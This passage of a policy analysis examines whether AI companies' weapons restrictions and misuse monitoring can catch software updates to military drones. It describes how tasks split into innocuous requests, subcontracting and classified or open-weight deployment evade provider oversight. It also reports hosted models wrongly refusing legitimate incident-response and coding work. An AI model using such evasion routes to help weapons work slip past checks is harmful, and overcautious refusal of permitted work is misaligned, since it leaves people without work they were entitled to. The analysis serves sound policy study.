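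The Pentagon was also worried about updates to Claude itself. Michael wrote in a March memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, or that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data. The California court found no support for this. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for military systems, the model stays the same and the company can't access it. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone approves it for operational use.

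The Pentagon already tests every version of at least one AI product. It gives the model realistic prompts and compares the answers with earlier results and with human answers. But these tests can't show whether code the model later writes for a drone will make the drone hit the wrong truck.

### OpenAI's limit on directing weapons

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and published part of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including one against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The restriction in the contract language quoted in the same post is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", except that the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

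"Direct" describes what a model does while a weapon is operating. If OpenAI's model writes the code for update F, the drone's own software directs the later attacks, so the clause probably doesn't apply. The clause is narrower than OpenAI's public usage policy, which bans "weapons development" as well as use. That ban doesn't appear in the published excerpt, and it would be hard to reconcile with "all lawful purposes".

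The clause also applies only where other rules require human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. If senior officials approved the drone without its confirmation step, they could also conclude that policy no longer required human control over it. OpenAI's contractual limit would then not apply to the drone, even if OpenAI's model were directing it.

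### Testing "before deployment"

Another sentence in the contract cites Directive 3000.09 and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of "any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" before deployment. Suppose the army tests the small attack drone in January, issues it in March and retrains its recognition model in June (update D). Under the military meaning of "deployment", the January tests satisfy the clause permanently, but under the software meaning, the June model needs its own tests. OpenAI's post mostly uses "deployment" in a third sense, to mean where its own models run.

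The tests are meant to ensure that systems "perform as intended in realistic environments". That favours checking the June model, because January's results can't establish this for weights that didn't exist yet. The Pentagon could reply that a contract about weapons uses the word as weapons buyers do, and that the directive already has separate rules for modified systems.

The best reading is probably between these two. The sentence begins by citing the directive, so a lawyer would look there to see what the sentence requires, and the 2023 edition calls for new tests after some changes but not after every release. OpenAI's clause would then add little for updates beyond what the Pentagon already had to do. It would also have the directive's unclear threshold for retraining.

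Another difficulty is that the phrase "use of AI in" a system most naturally covers the recognition model on the drone, even if another company made that model, and not code that OpenAI's model wrote. If OpenAI's model corrects the drone's camera timing (update C), for example, the result is ordinary firmware with no AI in it. The excerpt also doesn't specify who carries out the tests or what counts as passing, and it gives OpenAI no right to see the results.

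### Rules fixed as they stood at signing

OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its systems must still meet those standards if the government later changes them. This could matter soon, because Trump has ordered a new edition of Directive 3000.09. If the new edition let officials skip tests for minor releases, OpenAI could insist on the tests required by the 2023 edition wherever its system was involved.

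The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's explanation. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the limit on directing weapons gives no date and refers only to what law, regulation and policy require. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time, and the department writes that policy itself. The explanation is evidence of what OpenAI meant, but other parts of the contract would have to settle the question.

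Fixing the edition of the directive prevents anyone from weakening the rule, but it doesn't set a baseline for the weapon, which can still change. Ten small releases could cut the operator's ten-second wait by more than half, as in the earlier example. Before the first release and after the tenth, the test in the 2023 directive is whether people can exercise "appropriate" judgment, and officials could answer yes each time.

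The parties can also change the contract. On 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI announced added language on domestic surveillance but no change to the weapons clauses. The Pentagon announced another round of agreements on 1 May, and Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms were still the same as in February.

### The cloud-only limit and its gap

OpenAI relies most heavily on providing its models only through the cloud and not installing them on edge devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. It argues that its models therefore can't power fully autonomous weapons, because this "would require edge deployment".

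That point makes sense for a drone facing jamming, because a model in a data centre can't steer it once its radio link has failed. It is less convincing for weapons with a dependable connection, such as an air-defence battery on a cable, which could receive its targets from a distant server. For those weapons, the limit on AI independently directing them matters more than where the model runs.

The cloud-only limit has a larger gap for updates, because code written in the cloud can be installed on a weapon. Suppose a programmer at a drone company, with access through a Pentagon contract, asks OpenAI's cloud model to remove the confirmation step. The model returns a few lines of code. Once the code has gone through the pipeline and crews have installed the release, the drone attacks without approval, even though no OpenAI model has ever been on board.

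Retraining can follow the same route. OpenAI's model could label thousands of pictures of disguised tanks and write the training program. Engineers would train a small recognition model with these and load its weights onto the drone. The small model is a separate product, although much of what it has learned came from the large one. The published language doesn't extend the cloud limit to code, labels or weights that leave the data centre. OpenAI presents the limit as part of the agreement but doesn't quote the contract wording, so the full text may go further.

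The table shows how Anthropic's exception and OpenAI's two weapons clauses would apply to the small attack drone. "Yes" means the term would bar the update or require tests for it.

| Update | Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI: no independent direction | OpenAI: testing, if "deployment" means each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Security patch | No | No | Probably not |
| B. New radio settings against jamming | No | No | Probably not |
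| C. Fix for a timing fault that causes misses | No | No | Disputable |
| D. Retraining to recognise disguised tanks | No | No | Yes |
| E. Adding a new class of target | No | No | Yes |
| F. Removing the operator's confirmation | Disputable | Probably not | Yes |

The timing fix is disputable because it leaves the recognition model unchanged but affects how well the drone acts on the model's output.

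OpenAI has one safeguard that could directly address coding requests. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around its models, and could update the classifiers that screen for forbidden uses as fast as the weapon's software changes. In principle, a classifier could block a request to remove a confirmation step. But the excerpt does not specify what happens if OpenAI blocks something that the Pentagon considers lawful.

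The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a disputed contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the language in a draft, and the Pentagon said that no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The version signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

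That contract also places OpenAI engineers with military units to help staff use the system. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that they can work in combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or field. An engineer there might notice that a requested update would remove human control from a weapon, but might also be helping the unit write that update. The "System Oversight" section could explain which role comes first, but the government blacked that out too.

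### Google, xAI and the terms nobody has published

Less is known about Google's and xAI's terms. The Intercept reports that in all four contracts from 2025, the Pentagon and the companies envisaged "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses that include "autonomous systems". They therefore expected to keep improving the models for military work after signing.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced deals to use AI from eight companies, including Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), on classified networks. Warren wrote that the department had disclosed little about these deals except that they allow "lawful operational use", and she asked for the full terms and any safeguards on autonomous weapons. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it obtained, but it was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks, which may contain limits like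 OpenAI's or no limits.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that balancing the risks is a job for the president and the secretary. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, added the practical concern that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

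Frequent updates make this concern more serious. A unit facing newly disguised tanks can't wait long for a retrained model, and a refusal by the coding model could leave its drones useless in the meantime. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Such calls might work for a rare operation, but they would hardly work for a team that releases an update every two weeks.

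The courts disagreed about how real the danger was. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court found that the incident the government's lawyers kept citing involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The companies base their argument on knowledge of their own products. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models fail, not from doubts about military expertise. Similarly, a brake supplier can refuse to certify its brakes for a heavier truck without claiming authority over the haulage company's business. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But the court held that the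 Pentagon may not punish a company for stating its objections in public.

Some critics distrust both the AI companies and the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. She agrees with the Pentagon on that point, but she also doubts that companies should assess the risks of their own products and wants independent assessment instead.

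Under the Army's rules, a retrained recognition model may not count as a substantial change, so it could go into service without a new legal review. If the AI company's contract allows "any lawful use" and sets no separate limits, it would give the company no grounds for refusing to help. "Any lawful use" would be a reasonable standard if somebody reliably checked whether each important update was lawful.

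## Can an AI company tell that a coding task is a weapon update?

A usage policy or contract can stop a weapon update only if somebody recognises the work as one. An AI company often can't, because programmers usually split the update into backlog entries and give each one to a coding model as a small task, such as fixing a filter, speeding up image recognition or repairing a test script. Many of these tasks are the same for a drone that photographs crops as for one that attacks tanks.

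### What the provider sees

A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the provider or a cloud company. These computers receive the programmer's request, the earlier part of the session and the files the coding tool sends. The provider also has some details about the account. It normally doesn't see the drone, its specification or the crew's complaint that led to the request.

An AI company may not be able to tell from the code alone. Hobbyists use ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot program, and 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that Ukraine used it in the June 2025 strike on Russian bomber bases. A programmer who asks a model to fix ArduPilot's altitude control could be working on a hobby drone or an attack drone.

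ArduPilot's developers also have difficulty telling whether their work will end up in a weapon. In their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they pledge not to "knowingly" support turning vehicles that run ArduPilot into weapons, and to try to understand the purpose of their work when they have reason to suspect a weapon. A volunteer who fixes the altitude control for a farmer keeps this pledge even if an army later copies the fix.

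Civilian and weapons work also require some of the same skills. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, the company Andon gave 15 models a set of drone tasks. The models did best at detecting and following things. A programmer might want those abilities for filming a cyclist or for chasing a truck.

### Three tasks from one update

Suppose engineers are retraining the small attack drone to recognise disguised tanks (update D). In one week they give a coding model three tasks.

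| Request | Why a crop-survey company might ask | What it does for the attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a filter that lets through sudden jumps in the height reading | Pictures taken from a steady height fit together better | The camera's view is steadier while the drone looks for tanks |
| Make image recognition run faster on a small processor | The drone can count weeds while it flies | The drone can find tanks while it flies |
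| Repair a test script that stops when a picture has no label | Some pictures of fields contain no weeds | Some pictures of the front contain no tanks |

Nobody mentions a tank in any of the three requests. If the provider refused them all, it would also have to refuse the crop-survey company, so it has to look for clues in the context of the requests.

The repository might contain a document describing how the operator confirms an attack. But engineers often keep general code in a separate repository, so the repository with the height filter may contain nothing military. Words that sound military can also mislead, because in drone software "arming" usually means allowing the motors to turn, and a "payload" can be a camera.

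The data labels are a better clue. A list such as "wheat, thistle, bare soil" suggests a farming product, while "tank, truck, tank under netting" suggests a military one. However, recognition models work with numbered classes (0, 1, 2), so the test script would run without the names, which may be in a file that the coding model never opens.

Account history could settle whether the filter was for a weapon if the same customer had asked for help with an army's tender a month earlier. It would be less conclusive if the customer made both survey drones and attack drones, because the provider still would not know which drone the filter was for.

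Removing the operator's confirmation (update F) can be even harder to spot. The purpose is obvious if the setting's values are "hold" and "attack", but if the programmers stored it as true or false under an uninformative name, the company sees only a request to change a flag.

### Monitoring across sessions

Providers have started to look at many requests together. In 2025 Anthropic described a method that summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can see patterns. In its example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a fraud that depends on thousands of false clicks.

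This requires the provider to keep records. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to store nothing, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company explained that some misuse is visible only across many requests. By default its staff cannot read the records, but a small group of approved reviewers can when, for example, an automated system flags something.

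Thirty days is a small part of a weapon's life. A team that releases software every two weeks would make two or three releases in that time. In the earlier example of the operator's shrinking wait, a reviewer would see only a cut of 15 to 22 percent, not the full fall from ten seconds to 4.3. Anthropic can keep material for longer only if a person or system has flagged it.

Many companies objected to the 30-day storage because they handle confidential data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under it, customers can hold the records in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Until the service is ready, eligible customers can use two of the most capable models without the storage.

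The arrangement suits a bank that fears a thief has stolen its passwords, but it works badly for weapon updates because a drone maker that broke the weapons ban would itself receive the flags. The announcement also names cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as things the systems look for, but not conventional weapons. Filters that block a request immediately are a separate safeguard, though they have less context.

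### The cases in the September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence that an AI company can sometimes recognise weapons work. It covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases connected with conventional weapons. The table uses Anthropic's own assessment of who was involved.

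| Who | What the work was for | New or existing weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons-engineering cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software, in a programme for a guided rocket and two kinds of missile | New; the cell test-fired a rocket |
| Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification, a proposal and some software for an anti-torpedo system | Proposed |
| A small freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without an operator | New; tested in simulation and on circuit boards |
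| A Chinese defence researcher | Software for planning jamming and attacks on air defences | New planning software, in 12 versions |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with both civilian and military uses | No weapon software |
| A Chinese writer on defence intelligence | Collecting public information on foreign directed-energy weapons | No weapon software |

Anthropic says that people in the first four cases built and refined software for hardware and firmware they already had, but it doesn't describe any of the projects as an update to a weapon already in service. The cases show that the company can find some weapons programmes. Updates are harder to find, because a programme produces months of specifications, simulations and test plans, whereas an engineer might finish a timing fix in an afternoon.

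The Yemeni case comes closest to an update. The rocket appears to have failed its field test, and within hours the cell asked Claude to help work out why. If the rocket had already been in service, the same request would have been for a repair, like the one the Patriot needed in 1991. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the company has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

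The Russian and Chinese cases contain clues like those in the crop-survey example. The Russian team trained a recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine and sorted its targets into "enemy" and "friendly". The Chinese researcher's planning software got a new default scenario partway through the project, with 12 targets in Taiwan. In the Moscow case, by contrast, Anthropic found each request "individually mundane", since anybody might ask for a price or look up a supplier.

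In all four software cases the work was also spread over many sessions, so checking one session could miss the work's purpose. Anthropic banned every account it could link to these projects and shared information with governments and other companies where it thought appropriate. It introduced classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and powerful explosives.

Anthropic found and described these cases itself, and chose them as notable examples. Outsiders can't check most of its conclusions about who was involved. The six known cases could be nearly all the weapons work on its platform or a tiny part of it.

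The cases may also have been easier to find than an ordinary contractor's update. In at least two of them, Anthropic cited both its usage policy and its rule on which countries it serves. A drone company in a country Anthropic serves would break only the weapons rule, and its account would look like any other engineering firm's.

### Subcontractors, classified networks and downloaded models

When work is subcontracted, the person who writes the code may not know its purpose. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A drone maker could hire a freelancer to speed up an image-recognition library without saying that it would be used to identify tanks. If Anthropic asked the freelancer what the code was for, the freelancer might unknowingly give a wrong answer.

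States have organised whole research programmes this way. Anthropic's threat report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed their work was basic science or defence.

On classified networks, the customer's purpose may be plain, but the provider can't see the requests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it can't see what its models do once the Pentagon has deployed them, and has no "kill switch" for them. The California court later agreed that the company has no access to them. If a military programmer on that network asked Claude to remove the drone's confirmation step, Claude's training might lead it to refuse, but nobody at Anthropic would know about the request. OpenAI keeps more control because its terms allow only cloud deployment, where it runs its own filters.

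Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't see what a copy on somebody else's computer is used for or withdraw it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight models it tested were less capable than the best closed ones but could already do some of the same weapons work in simulation.

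A ban on an account may therefore only inconvenience a determined team. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences also ran a model on an internal network and connected the planning software to it, so Anthropic's ban removed only one of the two models. The Yemeni cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. Losing a better model can still slow a project, particularly one that used Claude in place of software engineers.

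### The cost of refusing the wrong people

A provider could catch more weapon updates by blocking anything suspicious, but most of the people it blocked would probably be civilians. Suppose that one in 10,000 drone-coding sessions concerns a weapon, and that a filter catches 90 percent of these sessions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. In a million sessions, the results would be:

Weapon sessions blocked: 100 × 0.9 = 90

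Civilian sessions blocked: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

The filter would block about 111 civilian sessions for each weapon session. These rates are invented, and a provider that also examined the account's history could do better. But weapons work is likely to be a small share of all coding, so even a fairly accurate filter can block mostly civilian sessions. This is a problem for a company that acts on suspicion, as Anthropic's policy now allows. Anthropic expects its weapons classifiers to be imperfect, because the same engineering has civilian and military uses.

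The clearest example of a harmful refusal comes from computer security. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its engineers wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which required submitting real attack commands to a model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

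The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. It completed in hours a reconstruction that would normally have taken days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack, but did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. Engineers securing a drone's radio link (update A) could have the same trouble, since they also have to study attacks. A small company may not have the computers to run a large model itself.

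Other complaints concern more ordinary work. SC Media reported that users of Claude Opus 4.7 saw a surge in wrongly blocked requests, some for standard software development. In *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, the independent user yurukusa (2026) listed blocked tasks that included loading firmware onto devices, which every drone maker has to do, whatever its drones are for.

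*Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a block after a request to change a flag from true to false. The same edit could remove the operator's confirmation from a drone. The filter was probably not responding to that possibility, because the same user got the same error after asking for "Hello, world!", a beginner's first program.

These reports come mostly from users and concern security filters rather than weapons filters, so they don't show how often weapons filters block civilian drone makers. They do suggest that a stricter weapons filter might block some civilian work. A company whose drones drop medicine has to calculate where a package will land in the wind, and its programmers might have trouble getting help with that. If the filter blocked a fix for a drone that sometimes flies into people, the delay could be dangerous.

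### How far better wording helps

Clear wording helps most when the customer wants to comply. A drone maker's lawyer who reads a ban on "modifying" weapons can tell the engineers not to use Claude for the timing fix (update C). The lawyer knows what the code is for, so the rule works even if Anthropic would never have recognised the task as a weapon update.

The wording of a restriction also determines how much a provider has to find out to enforce it. A list of labels that includes tanks may be enough to apply a ban on modifying weapons, but not a ban that exempts repairs. A rule against removing human approval is narrower and covers a more serious change, but the provider has to know what a particular flag controls to enforce it. The rules that would interfere least with harmless work can therefore be the hardest for an outsider to enforce.

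Broad wording means that investigators who have found a weapons project don't have to argue about whether the work was development or upkeep. It doesn't help them find the project, and it doesn't stop a freelancer who doesn't know where the code will go, a customer who lies or an army that runs a downloaded model. In those cases, the limit has to be applied by someone who already knows the purpose, such as the manufacturer, the programme office that ordered the update or the lawyer who reviews it.

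## How could a restriction be written so that it still works when updates never stop?

Drafters can base a restriction on something other than lifecycle stages, such as the function an update changes or where the AI model runs. Each of the six designs below does this and includes a sample clause for the small attack drone. An AI company could put such a clause in a usage policy or a military contract, and a defence ministry could put it in its own rules.

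### A ban on work on weapon functions

> Customers may not use the model to create, change, test or repair any function that finds, selects, aims at or attacks a target, whether or not the weapon is already in service.

The last few words prevent a customer from arguing that the drone's development ended years ago, and "repair" prevents the argument that the timing fix is only upkeep. The clause covers updates C to F. It doesn't cover the security patch if the patch is in, say, the operator's login screen. Whether it covers the new radio settings is debatable, because the pilot steers the drone by video sent over the same radio link.

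The clause also blocks work that hardly anyone would object to, such as rewriting the guidance program in a newer language or writing a test for whether the drone mistakes buses for tanks. To apply the clause, a company needs to know that the code is for a weapon and which function it serves, but it doesn't need test results.

A determined user could make the change outside the targeting code. The late timestamps come from the camera, so a programmer could present the timing fix as camera synchronisation, which also improves the drone's recordings. Linking the drone to a separate target-ranking program would leave the targeting code untouched too. Adding "or any change that alters how such a function behaves" to the restriction would cover both workarounds, but the company would then have to know how the parts of the drone work together.

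### A trigger measured from a fixed baseline

> A change needs written approval if, compared with version 1.0, it adds a class of target, reduces a person's control over attacks, or alters any listed measure by more than 10 percent. All changes since version 1.0 count together.

Suppose the listed measures are the hit rate against moving trucks, the share of tanks detected, the number of false alarms and the time the operator has to stop an attack. The new class of target and the removal of the confirmation step automatically need approval. The timing fix also needs approval if it raises the hit rate from 60 to 90 percent. A retrained model that produces two-thirds more false alarms needs approval no matter how many more tanks it detects. If each release in a series cuts the operator's time to stop an attack by 8 percent, the second release triggers the clause.

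The sample clause is flawed because it counts improvements as well as losses. If a model halves false alarms, that counts as a 50 percent change, and the model has to wait for approval. Drafters could count only changes for the worse, but they would have to decide whether a rise or a fall is worse for each measure, which is easy for false alarms but hard for the hit rate.

Applying the clause requires test results for version 1.0 and every later release, which the manufacturer and the military have but an AI company usually doesn't. A manufacturer could avoid the comparison by selling the next release as a new product with its own version 1.0. It could also test new radio settings without jamming, so that the measured hit rate doesn't change. The person who gives approval should therefore choose the tests and decide when a new baseline starts.

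### A list of changes approved in advance

> The customer may use the model only for changes listed in the approved plan, and may release a change only if it passes the plan's tests. Any other change needs new approval.

This design is adapted from the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. The drone's plan might allow security patches, radio settings within a stated band, and retraining to recognise tanks under new disguises. A unit could install the retrained model on the day it tested within the plan's limit on false alarms. A new class of target would need new approval. The drafters could also name changes that no plan may include, such as removing the operator's confirmation.

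The plan works badly for faults that nobody foresaw. Neither the Patriot's clock error nor the drone's late timestamps would have been on any list, so crews would have to keep using the faulty version until somebody approved the fix. A general entry for "repairs" would avoid the delay, but a determined user could exploit an entry that broad. For example, "improve recognition of vehicles" could cover teaching the drone to find civilian vans.

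An AI company can apply this clause if the customer gives it the plan, but it would still have to trust someone else's test results.

### Permission for one version

> The customer may use the model to produce version 4.3 of the drone's software until 30 June. Any later version needs a new permission.

Each of the six updates creates a new version, so each needs a signature. If a signature takes five days and the team releases software every two weeks, finished work waits for more than a third of each cycle. The security patch waits as long as the update that removes the confirmation step, and the enemy can exploit the hole in the meantime. An official who receives 26 requests a year may also stop reading them carefully. Forces that keep several versions in service, as Russian drone crews do, would need several permissions at once.

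Unlike the other designs, an expiry date requires someone to review a weapon even if nobody has changed it. If a ministry's approval of the weapon itself expired, reviewers would see the newest field results and could catch drift or a flaw that the first tests missed. The ministry would need to allow a short grace period so that a late renewal doesn't leave a unit without drones in the middle of a battle.

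Version numbers and dates are easy to check, but a programmer can load new settings or weights without changing either. The clause should therefore identify the version by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the files. If the fingerprint covers the weights and settings as well as the program, changing a single value from "hold" to "attack" produces a different fingerprint.

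### A limit on where the model runs

> The model may run only in the supplier's data centres, and not on a weapon or on any device attached to one.

OpenAI's cloud-only limit is of this kind. Unlike the other designs here, it can be enforced by the supplier from its own records, without knowing anything about the drone. The limit keeps the supplier's model off the drone but blocks none of the six updates, because engineers can still run the model in the cloud and install what it produces on the drone. The user therefore has no need to relabel any of them. The limit does block harmless uses on board, such as an assistant that explains fault codes to a mechanic.

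Drafters could extend the clause to any code, labels or weights that customers produce with the model. The clause would then ban nearly every update, including the security patch, and the supplier could not track the files after they left its computers.

### A ban based on knowledge or intent

> Customers may not use the model for work that they intend, or know that someone else intends, to change how a weapon finds, selects, aims at or attacks a target.

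For the drone maker's own engineers, this clause covers the same updates as the ban on weapon functions. Unlike the ban, it doesn't apply to people who don't know where their code will be used, such as a volunteer who improves ArduPilot's altitude control for farmers. Adding "or have reason to suspect" would weaken that protection, because press reports of ArduPilot's use in the strike on Russian bomber bases give every contributor some reason to suspect. To enforce the clause, a company needs evidence of what the user knew, such as a tender document or a list of labels that includes "tank".

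The easiest way for a manufacturer to get around the restriction is to hire a freelancer who doesn't know what the code is for. The clause can address this by requiring customers to pass the restriction on to their subcontractors. The manufacturer then breaks the rule even if the freelancer doesn't.

Purposes also change after the work is finished. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe how the American military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep". An engineer who worked on the early video tool could truthfully have denied intending to help select targets.

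### The six updates under the six designs

For the table, we assume that users are honest and know what the code is for. We also assume that the approved plan lists security patches, radio settings and retraining on disguised tanks, and that the fixed baseline uses the measures and test results above.

| Update | Weapon functions | Fixed baseline | Approved plan | One version | Where the model runs | Knowledge or intent |
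|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Security patch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| B. New radio settings against jamming | Disputable | Depends on the tests | Allowed | Needs approval | Allowed | Disputable |
| C. Fix for a timing fault that causes misses | Banned | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval | Allowed | Banned |
| D. Retraining to recognise disguised tanks | Banned | Needs approval | Allowed if it passes | Needs approval | Allowed | Banned |
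| E. Adding a new class of target | Banned | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval | Allowed | Banned |
| F. Removing the operator's confirmation | Banned | Needs approval | Needs approval or banned | Needs approval | Allowed | Banned |

The approved plan is the most useful way to sort updates, because it allows routine retraining but blocks updates that add a new class of target. But somebody has to write the plan, run the tests and keep the results, and only a customer who admits to building a weapon will do that with an AI company. A public usage policy also has to cover customers who don't admit it, and for them a ban on weapon functions is more practical.

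### Proposals for the whole lifecycle in the UN talks

Governments have discussed a clause that resembles the fixed-baseline design but has no baseline. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) lists duties that apply before "potential deployment" and "throughout the entire life cycle". It doesn't use the word "update", but it calls on states to review any "further development of, or modifications to" existing autonomous weapons if these have a significant impact on the weapons' targeting functions or expected effects. It also calls on them to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time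 machine learning, without human intervention.

The clause on modifications has two gaps. It doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with, so a long series of small changes might never count as significant. It also covers only weapons that are already autonomous. The small attack drone isn't autonomous while a person approves every attack, so the clause wouldn't apply when engineers add a new class of target. Removing that approval would turn the drone into a new autonomous weapon, which another clause on legal reviews covers.

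Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers at an online consultation in January worried that the draft overlooked continuous updating. They wanted the text to require new training and technical support whenever an AI system is modified. A few also objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews and testing. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked in *Box IV* (2026) for these lifecycle measures to become part of a binding treaty.

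States argued about the modification clause at the last session, from 31 August to 4 September. Some wanted to delete it or merge it with the clause on new weapons. Ukraine's delegate defended it as an important safeguard against misuse, and Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine's support is notable because few countries update their weapons as often. Britain proposed "material impact" as the threshold because legal reviewers know the term. A speaker for Utrecht University suggested that reviews should check "continued" compliance with the law. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair used "material" throughout the next draft because "substantially" was too ambiguous. The new word doesn't settle much for a retrained model, because Buchan's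 test of material change has the same difficulty.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had weakened it, and the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Britain's delegate had explained traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's outputs. Its removal matters for updates because investigators would need such records to find out which version of a model caused a mistaken attack. The chair later described the report as including measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle", in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither the chair's summary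 nor Human Rights Watch mentions updates.

According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the report defines an autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of". The chair put on record that the purpose a system was designed for makes no difference, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them (United Nations transcript of 4 September). A definition based on capability suits a finished weapon, which inspectors can test, but suits a single coding task less well, because a height filter can't attack anything by itself.

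A definition based on capability could also help with update F. If the drone holds its fire only because one value is set to "hold", it arguably can already attack without an operator, so nobody has to notice when a programmer changes the value. But if "capable" includes whatever a future update might add, the definition covers nearly every drone with a camera and a computer. Drafters could avoid this by defining capability as what the weapon can do with the software now installed, under any available setting. EJIL: Talk! raises a similar concern about networks, that sensors and programs might need a legal review even if they only sometimes supply data to an autonomous weapon.

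The ICRC (2026) asked states to keep all the draft's elements and to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Such a ban would not have to specify a lifecycle stage or a baseline. Adding people to an autonomous drone's targets would violate the ban whether this happened on the drone's first day of service or ten years later.

In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled, and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous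 weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The agreed phrase does not mention updates or the lifecycle, so any duty to review modified weapons will have to come from later talks, in which a single state can block it.

### The REAIM process

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a separate series of international conferences. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that REAIM took up recommendations that a global expert commission published in September 2025. The commission wanted human responsibility to cover a military AI system's entire life cycle, which CIGI describes as running from design and testing to real-world oversight. CIGI's summary doesn't mention updates. Oversight of a weapon in use could include checking each new release, but a government could also read it as supervising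 the people who operate the weapon.

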